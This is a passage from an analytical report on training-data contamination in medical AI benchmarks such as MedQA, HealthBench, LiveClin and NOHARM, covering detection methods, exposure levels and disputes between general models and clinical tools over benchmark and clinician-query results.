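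A controlled experiment suggests that the completion method can miss nearly all the items a model has trained on. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, deliberately trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on items from two recent non-medical datasets. When they then gave the models the beginnings of 100 of those items to complete, the method detected at most one. If a method detects 1% of the items a model has trained on, a check of 100 such items will find nothing 37% of the time.

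*MedFact* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for checking medical claims, gave models the first half of each text and compared their continuations with the originals. There was little overlap, with every model scoring below 0.144 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences from 0 to 1. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the models had not seen the benchmark. But a model that had been trained on the texts once or twice might have scored just as low.

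Nananukul and Kejriwal asked twelve models to complete 180 medical exam questions from their first halves, once naming the benchmark and once calling the text only a medical exam question. If a model had memorized the questions under the benchmark's name, naming it should have helped. The average ROUGE-L score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Near-verbatim completions were rare, at 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it. This is decent evidence against widespread word-for-word recall, but a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

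False positives are less of a worry with long passages, but they can occur when the missing half is formulaic, such as a list of normal vital signs followed by a standard closing question.

### Filling in a hidden option

Another test is to hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. In the allopurinol question, the model would see three enzymes and have to produce "thymidylate synthase". Knowing the right answer doesn't help much, since many other enzymes would be equally good wrong options.

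Chen and colleagues tested whether models could recover a hidden answer option in MedQA questions. GPT-4 did so 5.6% of the time and Llama 3 3.1%, and they concluded that MedQA was unlikely to have been in the training data. In earlier work cited by Nananukul and Kejriwal, however, GPT-4 recovered 57% of hidden options on MMLU.

Some options are easy to guess, such as the missing dose in the series 5 mg, 10 mg and 20 mg, and these inflate the success rate. The four-option version of MedQA can lower it, because a model that remembers the original question from a study site may supply the option that Jin and colleagues deleted and get no credit. But if GPT-4 had memorised most of the original options, it would still have supplied the right one about half the time, so the deletion can't explain a success rate as low as 5.6%. GPT-4 may still have remembered the questions and answers without the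 wrong options.

### Picking the original among paraphrases

Recognising a text is easier than reciting it. Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz asks the model to pick out an original item from a list that also includes three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and "none of these". A model that had seen the transplant question might pick the original "two weeks of tiredness and a sore throat" over "a fortnight of fatigue and a sore throat".

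Models also favour certain positions in a list, so the quiz begins with a round that contains only paraphrases. This reveals which positions the model rarely chooses, and the original then goes into those positions in turn. The best result is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects it for chance:

lower estimate = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is how often the model chooses the position when it holds the original, and *pₑ* is how often it chooses the same position when it holds a paraphrase.

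On items that Golchin and Surdeanu deliberately put into training, the upper estimate was between 70% and 87%. On items they left out, the upper estimate was between 2% and 5%, and the lower estimate was zero. The quiz is therefore far more sensitive than completion. Results can differ widely by method. For GPT-4 on the programming test HumanEval, OpenAI's own search of the training data found about 25% of the items contaminated, while the quiz estimated about 56% and completion estimated 0%.

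In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (August 2026), Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues gave the quiz to five models, using questions from Poland's board certification exams held between 2023 and 2026. On the 480 questions without images, the upper estimates of contamination ranged from 11% to 27% and the lower estimates from almost 0% to 17%. The researchers call these levels negligible.

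That reading seems generous. The lower estimate was above 11% for four of the five models, but zero for every unseen set in the original experiments. The two figures for Qwen3.6-27B imply that it favored the originals, choosing one position about once in 480 questions when that position held a paraphrase and 55 times when it held the original.

Models may have picked the original questions without remembering them, because DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the paraphrases and a model may prefer an examiner's natural phrasing to a version with substituted synonyms. The first round can't correct for this preference, because it contains no originals. Comparing exams held before and after each model's training cutoff would help, since a model can't have memorised the later ones. Pokrywka and colleagues urge caution for another reason. The quiz prompt normally names a well-known dataset, but theirs has no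 established name, so the estimates could be too low.

Sampling many answers to the same question can also help detect contamination. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 answers to each of a set of school arithmetic problems. A contaminated model's answers mostly followed one path on leaked problems but varied on others. This method could work for medical questions that require an explanation, but not for those answered with a single letter, which leaves little room for variation whether or not the model has seen the question.

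### Reconstructing the question from its options

In their reconstruction probe, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed a model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. A judge model accepted a reconstruction if it tested the same knowledge as the original question, even in different words.

The twelve main models reconstructed between 9.3% of the questions (Llama 3.1 8B) and 26.8% (Qwen 3.7 Plus). Models with higher exam scores tended to reconstruct more questions, with a correlation of 0.87. On average, a model correctly answered 88.4% of the questions it could reconstruct, compared with 81.0% of the others. These results would be expected if the best models had memorised the most questions, but they could also arise without any memorisation.

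Distinctive options can reveal what a question is about, as they did when GPT-5-mini guessed that a question was about a baby's foot. The four enzymes in the allopurinol question are all targets of well-known drugs, so the question is probably about what a drug inhibits, and allopurinol is one of only a few likely drugs. A model that knows more pharmacology will guess better and also score higher on the exam, so the correlation of 0.87 may reflect only differences in knowledge.

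Difficulty confounds the comparison of 88.4% and 81.0%. A question about a fact that many textbooks repeat is easier both to answer and to reconstruct from its options. To separate difficulty from memory, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question. Models that could reconstruct a question were hardly more likely to answer it correctly than models that couldn't. The odds ratio was 1.07, where 1 means no difference, and the difference was well within chance. The higher accuracy seems to come from the questions being easier, not from models recognising them.

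Measured in odds, the advantage is about 1.8 to 1 whether or not the models are given answer options. Its increase from 7 percentage points with options to 14.5 without them is therefore not, by itself, stronger evidence of memory. The gap between large and small models also doesn't grow when measured in odds.

Two model-based raters also inspected 120 accepted reconstructions. They agreed that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and that 10 didn't test the same thing as the original. Neither rater found a distinctive detail that only memory could have supplied. But the prompt had asked for the shortest possible question without invented patient details, so few such details could have appeared.

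The study's negative control uses newly written questions to test the judge, not the models' memory. For each of 120 benchmark questions, another model wrote one short question on the same point and one on a different fact. The judge had to accept the first and reject the second. On these and other difficult pairs, the judge agreed with independent model-based raters 93.3% of the time. It rejected 96% of the pairs they rated as different and accepted 84% of those they rated as the same. A lenient judge is therefore unlikely to explain the high reconstruction rates.

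The probe was not run on questions written after the models' training cutoffs, so it lacks a control. If Qwen 3.7 Plus also reconstructed about a quarter of those questions, its 26.8% on the old ones would not be evidence of exposure. If it reconstructed only 5%, memory would be the obvious explanation for most of its successes on the old questions.

Even if memory explained the whole advantage, it would add only 1.6 percentage points to the score of Qwen 3.7 Plus, which got 89.6% on all the questions that the probe covered and 88.0% on those the model couldn't reconstruct. This limit applies only to memorisation that the probe can detect. A model may have learned to get from a question to its answer without being able to work backwards from the options.

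### What do a negative and a positive result mean?

A negative result means only that one method found no trace of contamination, so its value depends on how often that method detects contamination known to be there. On the medical training splits, LLM Dataset Inference missed 10 of 14 known cases. At that rate, and assuming no false alarms, a negative result would lower a 50% initial probability that a model had trained on a benchmark only to about 42%. A negative result can therefore justify saying "we found no evidence of contamination", but saying "the model has not seen these questions" requires a sufficiently complete record of the training data or questions written after the cutoff.

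A positive result can be much more informative. If a model reproduces a long and unusual patient case almost word for word, it has very probably trained on that text. A statistically significant result on the order test is good evidence that the model saw the benchmark file, provided the published order was arbitrary. A high score on the paraphrase quiz or the reconstruction probe is evidence of exposure only if the same model scores much lower on comparable questions it can't have seen.

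A positive result does not by itself show how much exposure raised the score, since the model might have answered the same questions correctly anyway. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) explains that correcting the score requires estimating, for each question, whether the model memorised it and whether the model would have answered it correctly without exposure. The paper tests its corrections on pairs of models, only one of which was trained on the test items, so the score without exposure is known. Outsiders do not have access to a matching unexposed version of a commercial model.

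## Which benchmarks are most exposed to contamination, and does it explain the scores?

MedQA is the most exposed of the seven benchmarks, because its questions were online before it existed and its answers have been easy to download since 2020. HealthBench Professional is the least exposed, at least for companies other than OpenAI, because it became public only in April 2026. But exposure doesn't show that a high score comes from memorized answers. In the best-known dispute about this, general-purpose models beat two clinical products on MedQA and HealthBench, then beat them again on questions that had never been public.

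### How benchmark questions reach a model

Exam questions often circulate before anyone turns them into a benchmark. MedQA's US questions came from study sites, so a company that never downloads the benchmark may still train on them.

The benchmark's own files add another copy of each question, next to its answer. People then copy questions from the files. For example, the evaluation company Vals AI prints a MedQA question about a woman with signs of cystic fibrosis on the public page describing its test. Companies that collect web pages for training may pick up pages like this one.

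Models may also be trained on near-copies of test questions that appear in a benchmark's training split. Developers are free to use these splits, as Google did with Med-PaLM 2 and Med-Gemini. Warner and colleagues have made this easier by taking the eight benchmarks in their suite that have training splits and packaging them for reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for a good answer. MedQA was split at random, which could put one version of a question in the training set and another in the test set. MedMCQA's check for similar wording doesn't catch questions that ask the same thing in different words.

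Researchers create altered copies of benchmark items when they build new tests from old ones. AgentClinic turns MedQA cases into conversations, and JHealthBench-L translates HealthBench conversations into Japanese. Companies also train models on practice questions written by other models, and these questions may reword ones from a benchmark.

A public rubric also lets a company tune its model to the scoring without training on any benchmark item, for example by writing new conversations with similar rubrics. The model's score may then rise faster than the quality of its medical advice.

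Finally, a model that can search the web during a test may find the question and its answer there, even if it never trained on either. This is a risk for any public benchmark, and only checking the model's searches would reveal it.

### How exposed is each benchmark?

The last column of the table is a judgement of how easily the items could have entered a model's training data, not of whether they did.

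| Benchmark | Public since | Source text online earlier? | Answers public? | Training split | Opportunity for leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US part | 2020 | Yes, on study sites | Yes | 10,178 questions | Very high |
| MedMCQA, development questions | 2022 | Past exam questions | Yes | About 183,000 questions | High |
| MedMCQA, test questions | 2022 | Past exam questions | No | About 183,000 questions | Medium |
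| PubMedQA | 2019 | Yes, including the conclusions | Yes | About 212,000 questions, nearly all artificial | High |
| LongHealth | By 2024 | No | Yes | None | Medium |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | Yes, in the original wording | Yes | None | Medium |
| HealthBench | May 2025 | Only some opening questions | Yes, as rubrics | None | Medium, but high for tuning |
| HealthBench Professional | April 2026 | No | Yes, as rubrics | None | Low for models trained earlier |

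MedMCQA's hidden test answers protect it only partly, because the questions come from real exams and other sites may list the answers.

To limit contamination of MedXpertQA, Zuo and colleagues rewrote the questions and asked users not to post them. Some benchmarks include a marker string, a random sequence of characters that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. Developers can't use the marker to find copies that omit it, or the study site where a question first appeared. Licence terms that forbid training have the same weakness.

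The release date gives firmer protection, because a model whose training data end before April 2026 can't have learned HealthBench Professional from the published files. OpenAI's models are an exception, since the company collected the conversations through its own product and had them before they were published.

Exposure has been documented much less often than it could have occurred. Google is known to have used training splits, and Vitabile and colleagues flagged about three MedQA test questions. The leading companies keep their training data private, so the case that their current models are contaminated rests mostly on the opportunity for exposure.

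In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 56 medical benchmarks and found widespread failure to guard against contamination. They used MedCheck, their checklist of 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design through to its maintenance. Because they audited benchmarks rather than models, their results don't show how many models have trained on the questions.

### Near-copies that word searches miss

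The best evidence on soft contamination comes from outside medicine. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for *semantic duplicates* of benchmark questions. They define these as training items where learning to solve the item is enough to solve the test question, even if the wording is very different.

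The search covered a 1% sample of the data from Olmo 3's first stage of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each benchmark question, the team took up to 100 close matches from each of five training datasets. One language model judged whether each match was a real duplicate, and a stronger model checked the matches that the first model accepted.

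| Benchmark | Content | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Basic programming tasks | Semantic duplicates of 100% of the questions |
| CodeForces | Programming contest problems | Semantic duplicates of 76% of the questions |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | No duplicates |

Only about 4 in 10,000 items in the training data are duplicates, but the data are so large that most programming questions have at least one. The team reproduced the standard filters that several AI companies have published, and the most effective one removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

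Spiesberger and colleagues call their counts lower bounds because the first judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicates in a hand-checked sample. But false positives inflate the counts. With 500 candidates per question, a judge that wrongly accepted only one in 1,000 non-duplicates would find at least one false duplicate for 39% of questions. The first judge accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in the sample, so the counts depend heavily on how many of these mistakes the second judge caught.

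The team then trained models on exact or reworded copies of half of a benchmark's questions and tested them on both halves. On MuSR, both kinds of copy raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both halves. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the half used for training and 2 points on the unseen half. Reworded copies raised it by 9 points on the half used for training and 7 points on the unseen half. When the team mixed in reworded MuSR questions at the natural rate of 4 in 10,000, scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

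The gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, a pattern the paper calls *shallow generalization*. The model gets better at one benchmark's kind of question without getting much better at the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates brought no such gain.

Two features of the experiment weaken this interpretation. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the benchmark used as a comparison for MuSR, and guessing on that benchmark would score about 24%, so it may have been too hard to show any improvement. The training answers also included step-by-step reasoning by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the gain may come from learning how that model solves such puzzles.

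### Does this carry over to medicine?

The study didn't test any medical benchmark, but medical exams are a likely place for semantic duplicates. The question about the transplant patient, whose new gout tablet made azathioprine build up in his body, could have one. An exam-preparation website might describe a woman with bowel disease who takes azathioprine, starts a different gout drug that also blocks xanthine oxidase, and develops the same low blood counts. The two questions would share almost no wording, so Google's search for 512 matching characters would miss the second one, but a model that had learned to solve it could easily solve the first.

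The definition of a semantic duplicate is too broad to be useful for short factual questions. Under it, any quiz question about how allopurinol works is a duplicate of the MedMCQA-style question about it. A doctor is supposed to know that fact, and a model that learned it from a quiz knows it too. The gain in score is misleading only if the model learns patterns specific to one exam, such as which details its writers use as clues, and can't apply the knowledge elsewhere.

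The size of the effect is also likely to differ, because Olmo 3 is a small model (7 billion parameters) that had plenty of room to improve on MuSR. Like exact leaks, soft contamination should matter most where scores are low, as with small models or harder tests such as MedXpertQA.

Models score lower on MedBullets than on MedQA. This is consistent with shallow generalization, but harder questions could also explain the gap. A direct test would be to train an open model on reworded versions of half of MedQA, then compare its gains on the other half with its gains on exam questions from a different source.

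### General models against clinical tools

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) compared three general models with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models scored higher on a test of 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench conversations.

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* later published on the study, one reviewer objected that both benchmarks were public and that the researchers hadn't tested for contamination or used any unseen questions. Another thought it highly likely that the benchmarks were in the models' training data. That reviewer added that such comparisons partly measure how new a model is, because companies update general models more often and each update may add public questions to the training data. The editors asked the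 team to resolve the contamination problem and add a blinded evaluation by clinicians.

The team responded with 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, had typed into its internal GPT tool during their work. Each answer went to three physicians, chosen at random from a panel of twelve, who rated it blind on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team also updated the general models and added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

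Dennstädt's *Medicine*, a report for the German news site heise, gives the scores from the final paper, published on 12 June 2026.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
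| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

All three general models scored above both clinical tools on every test, including the one that used the hospital's queries. Because those queries had never been public, the team argued that contamination was unlikely to explain the gaps on MedQA and HealthBench.

This is a good argument against the idea that leaked answers produced the whole result. Leakage would also have had to be extensive to explain the MedQA scores alone. If each general model would have scored 89.6% without leakage, the same as OpenEvidence, Gemini would have needed to recall leaked answers to 75% of the questions to reach its score of 97.4%. GPT-5.2 would have needed leaked answers to 44% of the questions to reach its own score. Claude would have needed only 6%, because it beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, a difference well within chance.

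But the queries can't show how many points leakage added to any score. If leakage added five points to every general model's MedQA score, the models could still rank in the same order on the new queries. The general models could also search the web, so they might have found some MedQA answers there.

The comparison on public benchmarks also has a timing problem, unrelated to leaks. The team collected the clinical tools' answers between September and November 2025 but ran the new general models in February 2026, so some of the gap may reflect several months of progress. For the clinicians' queries, the team ran every system in February.

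All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but they agreed only weakly on individual answers. Their agreement was 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and in written comments the physicians often called its answers disorganised or incomplete.

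UpToDate's score depends heavily on its refusals. It declined 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, the answers it did give averaged about 3.68, roughly level with Gemini's. A refusal still leaves the clinician without help, but it is a different fault from bad advice.

### The companies' objections

According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), OpenEvidence responded by accusing the researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and asking the journal to retract the paper and apologise. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests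 as the hospital and journal required. He declined to comment further.

A conflict of interest would make outside checks more important, though it wouldn't by itself make the scores wrong. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. The researchers had published their rating guide and some sample queries, but not the full set. Keeping the other queries private protects them from leaking but also stops others from repeating the test.

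According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence's public criticism focused on contamination. The company posted examples of other models responding to common benchmark questions, and said that these models had already seen the questions and answers. Such examples prove little unless a model reproduces something it couldn't have worked out. The company also complained that HealthBench had marked one of its answers down by 20% for lacking a particular email header. That complaint is about the rubric and would apply even if no model had seen the benchmark.

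OpenEvidence has been inconsistent about exam benchmarks. Kucharski points out that it had publicised a perfect score on the US licensing exam the year before. It had also called the MedQA dataset flawed, but later announced Darwin's perfect score on it, as Bruce reported.

Two outside experts told Spichak the clinicians' queries were the most convincing part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, also thought overall ratings would favour the general models because they write more fluently. OpenEvidence's low clarity score is consistent with that. However, clarity was only one of four scores, and busy doctors need answers that are easy to follow.

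### The opposite result

Later that June, a second group, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), also used real questions from clinicians and found that OpenEvidence was best. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June. Without knowing which system had written each answer, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties.

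The study's main measure is the *win difference*, the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses. Ties count toward neither share. For example, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 45.0% of the time and less accurate 14.7% of the time, a win difference of about 30 points. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three. The last column comes from a separate check on 187 HealthBench questions.

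| System | Accuracy, OpenEvidence users' questions | Accuracy, HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −8.0 |

OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Longer answers tended to do better, but OpenEvidence led on accuracy even when its answer was shorter.

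OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the study's authors worked for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Just over half were registered OpenEvidence users, who might recognise or prefer its style. Its lead on accuracy was smaller among non-users but still clear, at 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among users.

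The source of the questions explains the disagreement between the two studies better than leaked answers do, because neither set of questions had been public. The hospital's queries came from people who had chosen to ask a GPT tool, and the second study's came from people who had chosen OpenEvidence. Clinicians may use the two tools for different jobs. The second study also left out follow-up questions and requests for translation, summaries or documentation, which general models may handle well.

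Each company has also had the chance to improve its product on the kinds of questions its own users ask. Feng and colleagues say this makes OpenEvidence's success unsurprising. GPT would have the corresponding advantage in the hospital study, but Gemini scored higher and Claude almost as high, so familiarity with users' questions can't be the whole explanation there.

The rating methods also differed. The hospital study had 12 physicians score each answer separately, apparently without matching them to questions in their specialty. The second study had specialists compare two answers side by side. It also used newer versions of OpenEvidence, GPT and Claude, although both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro.

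The HealthBench results are the most useful for judging contamination because both studies drew on the same public benchmark. OpenEvidence finished at least 14 points behind every general model when a panel of judge models scored answers against rubrics, but it came first when physicians chose between answers. If seeing HealthBench's questions in training had given the general models an advantage, they should have had it in both studies. The reversal is therefore more likely to come from the scoring, the physicians or the newer versions of the systems than from leaked questions. Training aimed at the rubrics is still a possible cause, since it would raise a rubric score without necessarily making physicians prefer the answers.

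In the second study, three judge models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) also rated the same pairs of answers as the physicians, without rubrics. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. The correlation between the physicians' rankings and the judges' combined rankings was −0.07. A panel of judge models may be a weak substitute for physicians, even when the models come from different companies.

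In a third comparison, OpenEvidence ranked first on real-world scenarios but not on standardized ones. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026) tested ten systems on 852 standardized scenarios and 365 real-world ones. OpenEvidence scored 0.363 on the standardized scenarios and 0.447 on the real-world ones. Eight of the other nine systems scored lower on the real-world scenarios than on the standardized ones, including Qwen3.8-Max, which fell from 0.448 to 0.213.

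Such a drop could occur because the models had trained on many exam-style cases or because they find real cases harder. OpenEvidence's rise doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers used it through its website and ran the other models under different conditions. They warn against generalizing from the two medical systems they tested.

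## Do new, private or regularly refreshed questions solve the problem?

New, private and regularly refreshed questions all make memorised answers less likely, but each remedy has a cost.

| Remedy | Why it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written after a model's training cutoff | The model can't have memorised the answers | They stay new only until companies train their next models |
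| Questions kept private | Companies can't download them | Outsiders can't check the questions or the answers |
| Questions replaced on a schedule | Each generation of models gets new questions | Experts have to check every new set, and scores on different sets aren't directly comparable |

### A newly sat exam in Brazil

National exams are an easy source of new questions because examiners write them anyway. In *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*, Marques (2026) used ENAMED 2026 to test nine general models and Charcot, a specialised model that the company Voa Health built for Brazilian Portuguese. The exam had 100 five-option questions, one of which the examiners cancelled. Marques ran each model on the exam five times, with the questions and options shuffled.

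| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Charcot | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 91.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.9% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2-exp | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.7% |

These scores use the preliminary answer key, which contained at least one mistake. All ten models chose B on a question about indigenous health knowledge, and the examiners later changed the answer from D to B. The correction adds one point to every score. On four other questions, seven or eight models gave the same answer, which didn't match the key.

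GPT-4o came out in 2024, before the exam, so it can't have memorised these questions. A model can therefore score about 90% on a national medical exam without any leaked answers, so a similar score on MedQA isn't by itself evidence of leakage.

But the result doesn't show that MedQA is free of contamination either. GPT-OSS 120B, which the team tested separately, scored 82.2% on the Brazilian exam, compared with about 91% on MedQA. Leaked MedQA answers could explain the gap, but so could the Portuguese text, the fifth answer option or the questions about Brazilian guidelines. A better test would compare scores on older and newer papers from the same exam, using candidates' results to check whether one paper was harder.

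A new exam rules out exact copies but not soft contamination, because examiners return to the same diseases and treatments every year.

Charcot's first place is harder to interpret. Voa Health funded the study, and three of the study's authors own shares in the company. Charcot's training data are secret, so outsiders can't rule out that the company updated the model after the exam. Its lead over GPT-5 is also less than three questions, which could easily be due to chance.

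### LiveClin: a new set every six months

LiveClin, released in February 2026, is designed to have all its questions replaced every January and July. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the first set from case reports, which are journal articles about individual patients.

1. The team collected reports from the first half of 2025 from PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. They sampled 2,150 across 72 groups of diseases.
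2. OpenAI's model o3 turned each report into three to six questions with ten options each. The questions follow the patient from the first visit to long-term care, and new details emerge along the way.
3. A second o3 agent criticised the questions. The first revised them until the critic judged all of them accurate and more than 60% of them complex. This left 2,092 sets of questions.
4. A third o3 agent compared each set with the original report and rejected doubtful ones, leaving 1,869.
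5. Physicians checked the remaining sets, and senior physicians reviewed their decisions. In all, 239 physicians took part and approved 1,822 sets. The team selected 1,407 of these, with 6,605 questions, to balance the diseases.

About 42% of the questions require a model to interpret an image or a table. One sample case follows a woman with knee pain from her first X-ray, through a biopsy and chemotherapy, to treatment for tumours in her lungs.

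A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question about it correctly. The best of the 26 models got credit for 35.7% of cases, but its accuracy on individual questions could be much higher. Cases have 4.7 questions on average, so a model that answered 80% of questions correctly, with errors spread at random, would get credit for only about 35% of cases (0.8^4.7 ≈ 0.35).

Physicians also answered 100 of the cases. Chief physicians did best, and o3 and GPT-5 were the only models to score above the less senior attending physicians, by a small margin. With 100 cases, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so this ranking is uncertain. The test may also favour o3, which wrote and screened the questions.

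Wang and colleagues estimate that each update takes about 11 days and costs $53,500, including $45,000 for quality checks. In a separate comparison, having models write the questions cost $244 per 100 case reports, while having physicians write them cost $4,534.

Each set is also useful only for a short time. The team relies on a gap of six to eight months between when companies collect training data and when they release a model. Training data that run into 2026 could include every case report used for the first set.

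### LiveMedBench: new cases every week

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from four online medical communities where verified physicians answer questions in English or Chinese. It uses models for nearly all the checking to keep up with the weekly schedule.

A small model, Qwen3-4B, extracts the patient's details, the question and the physician's advice from each discussion. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the advice with guidelines and research articles and drops the case if any of the advice contradicts them. Qwen3-4B then removes cases that contain details that were not in the original discussion.

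It also turns the physician's advice into a rubric with about six criteria. GPT-4.1 grades replies against the rubric, much as it does for HealthBench. A reply may lose points for leaving out something the physician mentioned, but it earns none for useful advice that the physician didn't think of.

Two physicians reviewed 50 cases and approved 96% and 91% of the criteria. On individual criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians less (macro-F1 of 0.76) than they agreed with each other (0.89). Its scores for whole cases had a correlation of only 0.54 with the physicians' scores. The process is much cheaper than LiveClin's, but its grades only roughly match those of physicians.

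The February 2026 version has 2,756 cases, the oldest from 2023. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models tested, at 39.2%. The team also scored each model on only the cases published after its training cutoff, or after its release if the cutoff was unknown. Thirty-two models scored lower on these cases than on the full set. Kimi-K2 dropped the most, by 4.0 points.

The gap between older and newer cases is larger than the drop from the full set to the newer cases, because the full set includes the newer ones. If half the cases were newer, a 4-point drop would imply an 8-point gap.

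### Why do scores fall on newer cases?

Yan and colleagues say the lower scores confirm a widespread risk of contamination. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pilot study for LiveClin, where GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points lower on cases published after its cutoff.

Contamination is only one possible explanation when a model scores lower on newer cases. Those cases may be harder, or they may depend on treatments and guidelines that weren't in the model's training data. In LiveClin, GPT-5's training data could have included the older case reports but not the questions, which o3 wrote later. Its higher score on older cases can't come from memorised answer letters, but it may come from memorised details of what happened to the patients.

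Yan and colleagues tested whether missing knowledge was to blame by letting models search medical texts before answering cases from January 2026.

| Model | All cases, no search | January 2026 cases, no search | January 2026 cases, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Search recovered all of Qwen's loss but little of GPT-5.2's, which suggests that missing knowledge matters for some models. However, the team does not report results with search on the older cases, where it might have helped just as much.

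Comparing models with different training cutoffs would be more informative. Suppose that model A's training data end in June 2025 and model B's in June 2026, and that both answer cases from early 2025 and early 2026. If A's score falls by 6 points on the newer cases and B's by 4, about 4 points probably come from the newer cases being harder, because B could have seen both groups in training. The other 2 points suggest that A benefited from having seen the older cases or from knowing the medicine of that time, though the comparison can't separate these two benefits.

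### NOHARM: scoring harmful advice

Most of NOHARM's cases are private. The benchmark, described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), is based on electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The description and results here are from the July 2026 revision.

Physicians selected 100 consultations, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists approved ten variants of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice. The cases and their variants make 1,100 tasks.

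Eight models then suggested appropriate and inappropriate actions for each case. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is a *harm of omission*, while recommending one rated 3 or lower is a *harm of commission*. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark severe potential harm, 2 and 8 moderate harm, and 3 and 7 mild harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action a severe rating.

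Here is an invented example for the transplant patient whose gout tablet made azathioprine build up in his body:

| Action | Rating | Weight | Does the reply recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send him to hospital today | 9 | 24 | Yes |
| Stop the azathioprine | 9 | 24 | No |
| Repeat the blood count tomorrow | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Start iron tablets | 3 | 1 | Yes |

*Recall* is the share of the appropriate actions, by weight, that the reply includes. Here it is 32/56, or 57%. *Precision* is the share of the recommended actions, by weight, that are appropriate, which is 32/33, or 97%. The main score, F1, combines them:

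F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 72%.

The reply also counts as a severe error because it leaves the patient on azathioprine. Actions that aren't on the list don't affect the score, so a reply could suggest something new and dangerous without being penalized for it.

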